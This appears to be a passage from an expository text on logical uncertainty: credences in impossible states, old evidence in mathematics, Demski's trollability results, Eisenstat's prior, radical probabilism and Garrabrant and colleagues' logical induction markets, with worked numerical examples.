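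Bjerring and Skipper's model avoids the collapse and seems closer to how people think. But it models belief rather than credence, and it describes which inferences a person can make, not how confident she should be before she makes them. Pettigrew regards it as complementary to his own proposal, because it can explain how someone discovers that a state is impossible, while his rules specify how she should then change her credences.

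Bjerring and Skipper objected that Hacking's approach doesn't capture what ordinary people can and can't infer. Pettigrew thinks that the cost of reasoning answers most of this objection. It also prevents the collapse, because a reasoner who should take each single step of a proof need not take all of them. If each step costs one cent of effort, a single step is nearly always worth taking, but a thousand steps cost $10, and the theorem at the end may not be worth that much to her. She can therefore be at fault for missing an easy consequence but not a remote one, and nobody has to say exactly where subtle impossibilities begin.

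### Credences in things nobody can say

Elliott has a different objection to spreading credence over impossible states. Probability theory normally assumes that if a person has a credence in a set of states, she also has one in the set of all other states, and if she has credences in two sets, she also has one in their overlap. This is harmless with ordinary possibilities. The states where "it is raining" isn't true are exactly the states where "it is not raining" is true.

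With unrestricted impossible states, both of those sentences are true in some states and neither is true in others. The set of states where "it is raining" isn't true then matches no sentence. The same goes for every other sentence, so the theory gives the person credences in at least as many inexpressible contents as expressible ones. Elliott accepts that a few thoughts might be inexpressible even in an ideally rich language, but doubts that most thoughts are.

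One could restrict the states until every set of them matches a sentence. Elliott argues that the only plausible way to do this is to require that exactly one of S and "not S" is true in each state, and that "S and T" is true exactly when S and T both are. But "not" and "and" are enough to express everything in propositional logic. A student whose states obeyed these restrictions could still doubt Peirce's law as her textbook prints it, but she would have to be certain of a long translation of it that used only those two words, and it is hard to imagine a real student like that.

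Elliott favours keeping ordinary coherence and accepting most of what it implies, partly because people may be less incoherent than they seem. Pettigrew's theory instead doesn't require a person to have a credence in every set of states, so it avoids contents that no sentence expresses. Elliott thinks this is a drawback, because many theorems that derive numerical credences from a person's choices, or from her judgements about which claims are likelier, rely on the assumption that Pettigrew drops. Elliott also suspects that without this assumption, the states become a complicated way of listing credences. That criticism is fair when any list of sentences counts as a state, but less fair to Pettigrew, whose states also constrain how credences change when a person learns some logic. This constraint can be loose, since for the mathematician with no opinion about p and q together, the states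 allowed any credence in p from 0 to 0.3.

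## When the known evidence is itself a proved fact

Mathematicians collect evidence for conjectures that they can't yet prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). Mathematicians believe it in large part because nobody has found an exception. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes weighing such evidence as part of how mathematicians discover proofs, along with physical analogies and reasoning from randomness.

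Sometimes the evidence is older than the conjecture. Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes and guessed that near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the rule behind the prime number theorem. The tables seem to support it much as Mercury's orbit supported relativity. But anyone who has counted the 168 primes below 1,000 is already certain of the count, so conditionalizing on it doesn't change their confidence in the rule.

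### Setting a theorem aside

Following Howson's method, we would ask how credible Gauss's rule is for someone who doesn't know the count. The physicist could suppose without contradiction that Mercury's orbit had no anomaly, because no law of logic requires one, but the supposition that there are 169 primes below 1,000 is contradictory. Someone who hasn't counted the primes spreads her credence over many totals, all but one of which are impossible. To work out what the count adds, she has to judge how credible the rule would be if there were 169 primes, or 120, so the question about old evidence becomes a counterpossible question.

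This makes the earlier repairs harder to use. Howson could say that the anomaly was logically independent of the physicist's other knowledge, so she could remove it and keep the rest. But the count of primes follows from the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If she removes it but keeps the rules, coherence forces her credence in it back to 1.

Garber's approach has a different difficulty, because in classical logic every statement entails every theorem. Once E is a theorem, "H entails E" is true for any conjecture H, even if H is about knots and E is about primes. The mathematician must therefore be learning something more specific, perhaps that a particular derivation leads from H to E without proving E on its own along the way. Garber's one rule for X doesn't express that.

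Christensen's measure, P(H|E) − P(H|not E), includes a probability conditional on a refuted supposition when E is a proved fact. For Goldbach's conjecture, that probability is clearly 0, because if 8 weren't the sum of two primes, the conjecture would be false. But Earman's objection then applies, because on this measure checking 8 supports the conjecture exactly as much as checking an eighteen-digit number.

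Hutter's starting credences don't prevent cheating in mathematics, even though they depend only on the length of a theory's program and not on what anyone would have believed. Demski imagines someone who claims to have found a way to predict the primes, but whose program contains a hidden copy of a standard method for calculating them. Other mathematicians would accuse him of cheating, as physicists would accuse Dr. Bad. But Dr. Bad's list got longer with every observation he copied, whereas a program that tests each number for smaller divisors is short and never needs to grow.

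Gauss's rule does badly in this competition. If we treat it as giving each number n a 1/ln n chance of being prime, it assigns the actual list of primes up to 1,000 a probability below 2^(−600). A program that tests divisors is therefore ahead by that point even if it is 600 bits longer than a program for the rule, and a longer table widens the gap. But the mathematician could already calculate primes. She wanted to know whether a general statement about them was true, whereas Hutter's method ranks programs by how well they predict the next number.

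### The paradox of ignorance

Paul Christiano's 2014 report on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences describes a case in which knowing more mathematics seems to be a handicap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2014) describes the main technical difficulty as relaxing logical consistency for limited reasoners while still letting them make useful inferences and learn from evidence.

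Two reasoners want to know whether some property φ(x) holds for every whole number x. Both have a machine that can check φ(x) for any particular x, but it gets slower as x gets larger. Suppose φ(x) does hold for every x, but nobody can prove this from the axioms both reasoners use. The reasoners also share the same definition of probability, but one can do much more calculation than the other.

Let both begin with credence 0.5 in the generalization, and suppose that if it is false, each case is like the toss of a fair coin. After n successful cases, a reasoner who learns from all of them has credence 1 / (1 + 2^(−n)). The strong reasoner has already proved the first ten cases, so the machine tells her nothing new until it reaches the eleventh:

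| Cases checked by the machine | Weak reasoner's credence | Strong reasoner's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

If the machine takes 2^x seconds to check φ(x), the weak reasoner reaches 0.999 in about 34 minutes. The strong reasoner can skip the first ten cases, but the next ten take 24 days.

Demski describes this as old evidence built into the prior, the credences a reasoner starts with. It is as if everyone had always known Mercury's orbit without observing it. Bayesians often answer the problem of old evidence by imagining that every hypothesis was available, along with its predictions, at the beginning. The strong reasoner has no such beginning, because she was never uncertain about φ(1). An ur-prior could supply one, but it would have to leave φ(1) uncertain, so building more knowledge into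 a prior isn't always better.

As one solution, Christiano suggested that the strong reasoner's credence in the generalization might rise while she proves the cases, by as much as conditionalization would have raised it. She would then begin at 0.999 and lose nothing. This result is desirable but hard to achieve.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, denies that there is a paradox. He argues that the strong reasoner knows other reasons why the cases hold, so the cases give the generalization less support. This is sometimes right. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41 × 41. On the coin-toss assumption, the forty successes would bring the credence that it always gives a prime to within one in a trillion of certainty. Number theorists can explain all forty successes with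 a fact about the number 163 that gives no reason to expect another. Someone who knows that explanation should treat the successes as weaker evidence for the generalization than someone who doesn't.

In a comment on the post, Demski accepts the argument when the known reasons have something in common that doesn't extend to larger numbers. But if the strong reasoner has a separate, unrelated proof for each case, nothing explains why every case keeps turning out true, and Demski thinks her credence in the generalization should go up. Another commenter points out that in Christiano's example the reasons are just calculations for small values of x, and nobody selected those values to mislead her.

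Demski also asks whether a more accurate prior can lead to less accurate credences later, on a reasonable measure of accuracy. The squared-distance score gives a simple example when applied to the generalization and its first ten cases. At the start, the strong reasoner's only penalty is 0.25, for the generalization. The weak reasoner has a credence of 0.75 in each case, so her total penalty is 0.875. After the machine has checked ten cases, the weak reasoner's total penalty is about 0.000001, while the strong reasoner's is still 0.25.

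### Dividing the credit between facts

Gietelink Oldenziel wants someone's credence in a generalization not to depend on the order in which they learned the facts. He proposes measuring each fact's contribution by its Shapley value, the average amount the fact adds over every possible order of learning.

Eells's example of a theory that starts at 0.5, and has credence 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F and 0.8 given both, shows how this works:

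| Order of learning | Change from E | Change from F |
|---|---|---|
| E, then F | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| F, then E | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.25 |

Unlike Eells's own account, the Shapley value treats E the same way whichever fact came first, and the two contributions add up to the total rise of 0.3. It also handles Christensen's deer example well, giving the droppings and the antler about 0.25 each, half of the total rise.

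This is a good way to divide a rise in credence among several facts, and it could help with the static problem. But it requires a credence in the hypothesis given every possible selection of the facts. The strong reasoner is certain of all ten cases, so her credence in the generalization is 0.5 given any selection, and every case gets a contribution of 0. To get a contribution above 0, she has to use the weak reasoner's credences, which give each case about 0.05. Those are the credences of someone who doesn't know the theorems, and the original difficulty was how to find them.

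### Adding a sentence as an axiom

Demski and Scott Garrabrant ran into a related problem when they tried to design sensible priors for mathematics. The axioms of a theory leave many sentences neither proved nor refuted. A complete extension of the theory settles all of them without contradiction, and a prior over complete extensions assigns probabilities to the different ways of settling them. Demski and Garrabrant noticed that there are two ways to update such a prior on a new sentence, and that they give different results. They called this the two-update problem.

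To see the difference, suppose the theory leaves just two sentences open, A and B. A program draws at random from A, not A, B and not B, keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those it has already kept, and stops once it has settled both. Before anyone learns more, A and B each have probability 1/2.

Now suppose the reasoner learns "A or B". She can condition on it, which amounts to running the program many times and discarding the runs where neither sentence is true. Or she can give the program "A or B" as an axiom and start again:

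| Outcome | Probability after conditioning | Probability with the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A only | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| B only | 1/3 | 3/8 |

A's probability is 2/3 after conditioning and 5/8 with the axiom. When a program with the axiom draws "not A", it has to make B true. Without the axiom, it would then draw "not B" half the time, and the reasoner would discard those runs.

For a finite number of axioms, we can define the probability of A in a theory with the axiom "A or B" as the old probability of A given "A or B". This doesn't remove the difference, because the non-Bayesian step is in how a program responds to proofs, and the definition doesn't change that. Nobody can calculate a prior over complete extensions all at once, so in practice a program approximates it by searching for proofs and rejecting the draws they show to be inconsistent. If the program discovers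 halfway through that "A or B" is a theorem, it starts rejecting draws and moves towards 5/8.

The strong reasoner learned her ten cases in this way too. Her prior absorbed them while she was calculating it, so her credence in the generalization may not have risen as it would have under conditionalization. *Open problem*, a post about what it calls thin logical priors, asks instead for a prior that a reasoner could refine by thinking longer, but that would absorb a logical fact only when she explicitly conditioned on it.

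Demski tried to build one by starting with a prior that encodes no logical relations between sentences and conditioning on each proof as it arrives. The simplest version treats every sentence as an independent coin toss. When the reasoner learns that φ entails a sentence ψ she has never considered, she rules out "φ and not ψ", which held half of φ's credence. This halves the odds of φ, meaning its credence divided by the credence in its negation. But φ entails "φ or ψ" for every sentence ψ, so there is no end to such entailments, and learning each new one halves the odds again. Likewise, every new sentence "φ and ψ" entails φ, and learning this doubles φ's odds. So the credence in a sentence that nobody can prove or refute never settles anywhere between 0 and 1, and where it goes depends on the order in which the reasoner finds these trivial proofs.

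Solomonoff's prior is more sophisticated, since it can find patterns in a list of truth values. But no program can print a complete list of truth values for arithmetic that respects the axioms, even with random bits, so the consistent lists together get probability 0. Conditioning on the laws of logic then means calculating 0/0, just as conditioning on a refuted sentence does. Giving the programs an oracle for the halting problem would raise the probability of the consistent lists above 0, but then no computer could approximate the prior.

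Another idea was to let programs list only the sentences they accept. A short program can list everything that follows from the axioms, so logic now gets a positive probability. But a program can list neither a sentence nor its negation, so their probabilities may add up to less than 1, and a program that can leave sentences undecided learns badly. Repeated draws can fill in the missing answers, but they bring back the two kinds of update. The last proposal in the series was a "backup machine", which answers every question and can revise each answer a limited number of times. Demski didn't know whether anyone could still approximate the probabilities after conditioning such machines on logic.

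### How to troll a mathematician

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that a large class of Bayesian reasoners have the weakness shown by the repeated halving in the coin-toss example. The simplest version of the proof, which is mainly Garrabrant's, applies to any reasoner who meets three conditions: a computer can calculate her credences, they obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and they give no theorem of arithmetic a credence of 0. If she is unsure of any sentence x, someone who tells her only true theorems can push her credence in x as low or as high as he likes.

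The argument has four steps:

1. There is a theorem t with P(t|x) no greater than 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 given x, and every sentence with a provable negation would be below it. A program could then separate the theorems from these refutable sentences, and logicians have proved that no program can.
2. Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is also a theorem, whatever x is.
3. When the reasoner conditions on "x implies t", she rules out "x and not t". That removes at least half of the credence in x and none of the credence in not-x, so the odds of x fall by at least half.
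4. She still meets the three conditions, so the troll can do it again.

If each theorem exactly halves the odds of x, ten of them lower a credence of 0.5 to about 0.001. The troll can then find theorems of the form "not x implies t", which double the odds of x. Twenty of those raise the credence to 0.999.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach-Tarski paradox). As Demski notes, learning this may make someone doubt the axiom. But the reasoner in the theorem conditions only on the sentence "x implies t" and ignores how it was proved. A human reader might see through the troll, because a proof of "x implies t" that just proves t never uses x.

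Demski had earlier proposed that the reasoner condition on "this sentence is provable" instead of on the sentence itself, so that she would respond to a proof in a way she would have endorsed before seeing it. He proves that such a reasoner is also trollable, though under slightly different conditions, and that for some sentences a troll can keep her credence swinging forever. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later doubts whether his assumptions about provability model a limited reasoner well.

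A troll can make the reasoner almost certain of something that she will later refute. The problem is therefore not limited to sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, for which bad credences may not matter much. Demski worries less about outsiders than about mathematicians who troll themselves by happening to look for proofs in a misleading order.

### Eisenstat's prior and its price

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone suggested to Demski that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where her information came from. If someone else picks balls out of a pit to show you, what you learn about the colours depends on how that person chooses. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that uses a version of this idea.

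A program gives every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It then draws sentences at random according to these weights, skipping any that contradict the earlier draws by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the sequence. This is the same kind of program as in the example with A and B, but Eisenstat also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner will learn things. When someone proves x to her at step n, she conditions on "the nth sentence is x", which tells her more than x alone.

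In the example, conditioning on "the first sentence is 'A or B'" gives A a probability of 5/8, the same as adding "A or B" as an axiom. So the two updates agree for sentences the reasoner learns this way.

The troll now has a limited effect. As long as the reasoner hasn't settled x, x could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below its weight. Not-x could also be next, so the probability of x can't rise above 1 minus the weight of not-x. If both weights are 0.01, the credence in x stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever the troll proves. Eisenstat also proved that the credences converge, and that the limit depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually learns but not on their order. If she eventually learns every logical truth, the limit is fully coherent.

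The protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01, because the weights add up to 1. For the infinitely many others, the troll can still swing the credence between 0.01 and 0.99.

A reasoner with Eisenstat's prior also learns very little from examples, which is partly why it resists the troll. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski calls the prior "dumb". It doesn't include the possibility of a hidden rule that explains the cases seen so far, and in effect assumes that the reasoner will eventually learn any such rule directly. Ten successful cases of φ(x) do little to make an eleventh more likely, because the program keeps drawing from the same weights. If the negation of the generalization has a weight of 0.01, no number of cases can raise the generalization's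 probability above 0.99. The weak reasoner in Christiano's example passed that level after seven cases.

Demski argues that it would be hard to have both. Imagine a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another. He gives a sketch of a proof that no Bayesian listener can meet all of these conditions:

- She gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a program could list.
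- She is certain of any claim the speaker makes.
- Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A computer can calculate her credences.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic one by one. After hearing enough of them, the listener can become more than 50% confident that he will eventually recite them all. Since she believes what he says, she must then give every theorem a credence above 1/2, including those he hasn't reached. The third condition keeps the refutable sentences below 1/2, so her credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. She can easily predict each new claim, but she can't work out everything her predictions imply.

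This doesn't quite prove that every prior that learns well from examples is trollable, and Demski doesn't claim it does. A reasoner could avoid being trolled by refusing to be certain of anything the speaker says. Demski finds that unappealing but has no strong argument against it.

### Learning without conditionalizing

The other option is to stop requiring that people learn mathematics by conditionalization. Richard Jeffrey already rejected that requirement for learning from ordinary observation. Someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain of any sentence that describes what she saw. Jeffrey's view, which he called radical probabilism, allows credences to change without any underlying certainty that explains the change.

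Demski applies the idea to thinking. A calculation can change what a person believes even if she had no sentence on her list beforehand that stood for its result. We can describe the change by the factor it applies to her odds:

new odds of H = old odds of H × factor.

If the strong reasoner lets each of her ten proofs double the odds of the generalization, her credence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.999, as the weak reasoner's did, even though her prior already assigned credence 1 to φ(1) through φ(10).

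Stephen Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) suggests why known facts might support such a change. Yablo calls conditionalization rigid, because learning E leaves every credence given E as it was. He thinks this is wrong when a person also changes her mind about how E came to be true, and he develops a more flexible rule from Jeffrey's. For example, a mathematician might be certain of the ten cases but think it equally likely that they have a shared reason or ten separate ones. If her credence in the generalization is 0.9 given a shared reason and 0.1 given separate ones, it is 0.5 overall. If studying the proofs makes her 80% confident of a shared reason, her credence in the generalization rises to 0.74. On Yablo's approach, two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds can also support different changes. This matters in mathematics, where all theorems are true in the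 same worlds.

Lewis's betting argument counts against anyone who plans to respond to a proof in any way other than conditionalizing on it. Demski similarly worries that a reasoner who doesn't conditionalize on proofs would want to change herself into one who does. A radical probabilist can answer that these arguments assume she can list in advance what she might learn and how she would respond. Someone who is about to think about a hard problem usually can't.

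Some constraints remain in Demski's version of the view. A person's credences should settle down in the long run, which rules out a lifetime of trolling. They should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims she believes to degree 0.8 turn out to be true. And she should trust her future credences if she expects to reach them by a sound process. When a reader asked how this trust follows from the probability axioms, Demski replied that it doesn't, and that he considers it the most sensible way to read them.

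These constraints don't determine the factor of 2, since the strong reasoner could have chosen 1 and stayed at 0.5. The natural argument for 2 is that each case was certain if the generalization was true and had a chance of 1/2 if it was false. But she has proved the case, so "a chance of 1/2" describes how likely it would have been if she didn't know the theorem. Radical probabilism permits her to use that judgement but gives her no method for reaching it.

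Demski considers the algorithm of Garrabrant and his colleagues the most fully developed alternative to conditionalization in mathematics. The algorithm revises its probabilities as more theorems are proved and as it learns which of its errors a bettor could exploit.

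## Logical inductors and what they say about refuted sentences

A program that acts only on proofs divides sentences into those it has proved within its time limit and those it hasn't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method, as one way of giving unproved sentences something like probabilities. The method treats each sentence as a stock. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's credence. A price of 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" means a credence of 1/10.

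### A market in sentences

The market opens every day, forever. The reasoner posts prices and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a deductive process adds theorems to a public list. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader can use all the prices so far, including that day's, to choose its orders. It has to work efficiently, so its running time on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders:

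| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | Buy 4 | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | Sell 3 | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | Sell 1 | −$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Once "1 + 1 = 2" appears on the list of theorems, the trader's four shares in it are worth $4, and the trader owes nothing on the three shares it sold in the opposite claim. It still owes $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so its profit is 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

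Because some sentences are never proved or refuted, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares separately in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence, respecting "and", "or" and "not" and making every theorem published so far true. These worlds play the same role as Pettigrew's personally possible states. Many of them are logically impossible, and each new theorem removes some.

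A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Every share is then worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each one it buys, and its total gains grow without limit.

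A trader can also profit from sentences that never get settled. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but the axioms prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

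The logical induction criterion is weaker than the requirement in the Dutch book argument because it forbids only unlimited gains. A bookie who has computed a single digit of pi can still take 90 cents from a logical inductor. A reasoner can therefore be unsure about logic and still meet the criterion, but for the same reason the criterion leaves some bad answers about refuted sentences uncorrected.

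### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single trading firm and then sets prices that the firm can't exploit.

The firm works through a list that includes every efficient trader. Trader k joins on day k. The firm runs copies of it with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and reduces a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It then multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2. So if any one trader could make unlimited gains, the firm would too.

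The other half of the algorithm is a market maker, which works out how the firm would respond to different prices before posting any. If the firm would buy a sentence, the market maker can raise the price to make buying less attractive. If the firm would sell, it can lower the price to make selling less attractive. At a suitable set of prices, the firm only buys at about $1 or sells at about $0, where it has almost nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds a good approximation.

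On day n, the approximation limits the firm's gain to 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The firm can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, in total. It can't exploit the market, so no trader on its list can either.

Several useful properties follow from the criterion:

- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 1 cent and 99 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So nobody can troll a logical inductor forever, as a troll could with some of Demski's reasoners.
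- The limiting prices are coherent. They are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute.
- If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1.
- If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof is. For a sequence of refutable sentences, the price tends to $0.

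To explain the last property, Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

Logical inductors also meet versions of the other constraints that Demski placed on learning without conditionalization. Their prices are calibrated, and in the long run today's price for a sentence matches the market's expected value for its later price.

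But these results concern the long run. Someone could set every price to $0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor if it recovered afterwards. There is also no computable limit on how long the price of a theorem may take to get close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

### "My price today is below 50 cents"

A market that trades in sentences about computer programs can also trade in sentences about its own prices, such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. If a trader bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one share at any other price, the market maker could not set a price at which trading stops.

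To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a small change in price can cause only a small change in the order. For example, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and trade less as the price approaches 50 cents. At 50 cents it trades nothing, so the market maker can post that price.

The sentence is false at exactly 50 cents, so a trader could make money by selling there. But trades must vary continuously with the price, so traders in effect can't read prices with perfect precision. A trader that sells a full share at 50 cents must also sell nearly a full share at prices just below, where the sentence is true and selling loses money.

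Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when its price that day is below p. They prove that the prices tend to p. When p is 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, but it is below 80 cents often enough to justify a credence of 0.8. By the next day, anyone with enough computing power can settle the sentence by checking the previous day's exact price.

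They compare this to a friend who can read your exact credences with a brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that at 10 o'clock tomorrow you will give this very claim a credence below 0.8. If you are nearly certain that you will, you have reason to think the claim is false, and if you are confident that you won't, you have reason to think it is true. Your credence should end up so close to 0.8 that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

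### Prices on a supposition

Conditional prices come from the ratio formula, with one change. On any day, the price of A on the supposition B is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B) if P(A and B) is less than P(B), and 1 otherwise.

The definition caps the ratio at 1 because prices on a given day may be incoherent. On day 17, for example, the market might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, and the ratio would be 12 without the cap.

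If both prices are $0, the definition also gives $1, so every sentence then has a conditional price of $1, including "1 = 2". Popper functions give the same result conditional on an outright contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this rule because it is convenient in proofs. They suggest that readers either ignore these cases or justify them by the principle that everything follows from a contradiction.

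The main theorem about conditional prices is that a logical inductor's prices on the supposition B form a logical inductor for its original axioms together with B. The same holds for a growing list of suppositions if an efficient program can produce it. For example, one could start with no axioms of arithmetic, condition on those of Peano arithmetic one after another, and get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

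As in the two-update problem, conditioning on a sentence and adding it as an axiom may give different probabilities, but both methods produce logical inductors for the same enlarged theory.

The theorem also covers some suppositions that are mathematically false. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" means that the axioms of Peano arithmetic lead to a contradiction. If they don't, the sentence is false, but Gödel proved that the axioms can't refute it, so its limiting price is above $0. On the supposition that it is true, the price of "some proof of a contradiction exists" tends to $1. The price of "a proof of a contradiction exists with at most a million characters" tends to $0, as it does for any other fixed limit. These answers are sensible because the axioms can rule out a proof within each limit separately, but not within all of them at once.

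So a supposition can be impossible and still have well-behaved conditional prices, as long as the axioms don't refute it.

### When the bet is off

The proof of the theorem uses a bet on A that counts only if B is true. To make this bet, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells r shares of B, where r is the conditional price of A. If B is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

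Let F be the claim that Fermat's last theorem is false, and C the claim that a non-modular elliptic curve exists. Suppose the market prices F at 10 cents and "F and C" at only 2 cents. The conditional price of C is then 0.2, which is far too low for anyone who knows Ribet's theorem. (The prices are invented.) A trader can buy one share of "F and C" for 2 cents and sell 0.2 shares of F for 2 cents, so the bet costs nothing:

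| What is true | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| F and C | $0.80 |
| F without C | −$0.20 |
| Fermat's last theorem | $0 |

When Ribet's theorem appears on the list, it rules out the second row. If nobody could ever refute F, a trader could then make this bet every day, gaining 80 cents each time in the worlds where F is true, without risking any further loss. The trader's possible gains would have no limit, so the market would have to raise the conditional price.

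But when Wiles's theorem appears, no plausible world with F remains, so every one of these bets is worth nothing. The possible gain of 80 cents per bet lasted only a finite number of days, which the criterion allows.

The trader could also have profited whether or not F was true. Once the market has Ribet's theorem, F and "F and C" are true in the same plausible worlds, so buying "F and C" for 2 cents and selling F for 10 cents earns 8 cents in every plausible world. This trade corrects crude errors while F has a substantial price, but it can never earn more per share than the price of F.

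Suppose the price of F has fallen to one in a million. The conditional price of C could then be almost anything:

| Price of "F and C" | Conditional price of C |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $0.0000002 | 0.2 |
| $0.00000098 | 0.98 |
| $0.000001 or more | 1 |

The worst and best answers differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A trader could profit from an error that small by trading millions of shares, but it has only finitely many days to do so before the refutation. After the refutation, other traders can profit by selling F in bulk, which pushes its price towards $0. The price of "F and C" also falls towards $0, and the criterion doesn't favour any particular ratio between the two prices.

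The theorem about conditional prices holds for F, but only trivially. F is inconsistent with the axioms, so eventually no plausible worlds remain in which to count a trader's gains. This means no trader can exploit the conditional market, whatever its prices are, so the theorem doesn't help answer the question about elliptic curves.

### How good the answers are before a refutation

Garrabrant and colleagues still see some reason for hope, because the market's prices must allow for F being true until the deductive process rules it out. If the proof takes a long time, they think those prices are likely to be reasonable. But they have no guarantee of this, and they admit they haven't found "anything satisfactory to say with confidence" about the market's answers to counterpossible questions.

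Their other theorems support this hope for some suppositions. Take a list of digits of pi so remote that traders can't predict them. On day n, suppose that the nth digit on the list is a 7, and ask whether it is odd. The price of "it is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The price of "it is a 7 and it is odd" tends to the same value, because the two sentences are true in the same consistent worlds. The conditional price of "it is odd" therefore tends to 1, and that of "it is even" tends to 0.

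About nine-tenths of these suppositions are false, and a long enough calculation will refute each false one. The market still gives the right conditional answer before then because no efficient trader can tell the false suppositions from the true ones, and so about one bet in ten counts.

A program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though nobody can prove this in general. The only way to prove it for a given input n is to run the program, which takes longer and longer as n grows. The question is whether the output for input n is odd if it is 3. The supposition that the output is 3 can be refuted for every n, so its price on day n tends to $0 as n grows, perhaps long before anyone finishes the calculation. The price of "the output is 3 and it is odd" also tends to $0, so the theorems that settled the answer for the digits of pi no longer determine the ratio of the two prices, even though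 3 is obviously odd.

This weakens the argument that a slow proof gives the market time to form good conditional prices. A logical inductor learns to anticipate refutations, and the better it gets at this, the sooner the price of a supposition that will be refuted becomes too small to support useful bets. Fermat's last theorem is a single sentence, not part of an obvious sequence, so neither example shows what a logical inductor would have answered in 1993. The criterion also guarantees nothing about prices in any particular year, as day 23 showed.

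### Old evidence in the market

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a "weak sense". Over time, the market gets better at finding patterns in data it already has and using them to set new prices.

This helps with the case of the strong reasoner, who couldn't learn from the ten cases she had already proved. Suppose an efficient program lists conjectures that each have ten proved cases. Suppose also that, in the long run, 90% of them are provable and the rest refutable, and that no efficient method of predicting which are which does better than using that overall rate. The price of the nth conjecture on day n then tends to 90 cents.

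A trader that buys these conjectures for less than 90 cents profits once enough of them are proved. The support from ten known cases therefore depends on how often similar conjectures turned out to be true, even if the market was never uncertain about the cases. Unlike radical probabilism, which left the size of the change to the strong reasoner, a logical inductor can learn a suitable change from experience, at least when there are many similar conjectures and proofs eventually settle them.

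The weak reasoner's credence in Christiano's unprovable generalization approached 1 as she checked more cases. A logical inductor's price for it can't approach $1, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is always below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also meet a requirement Gaifman proposed in 1964, that credence in a generalization should approach certainty as a reasoner sees all its cases.

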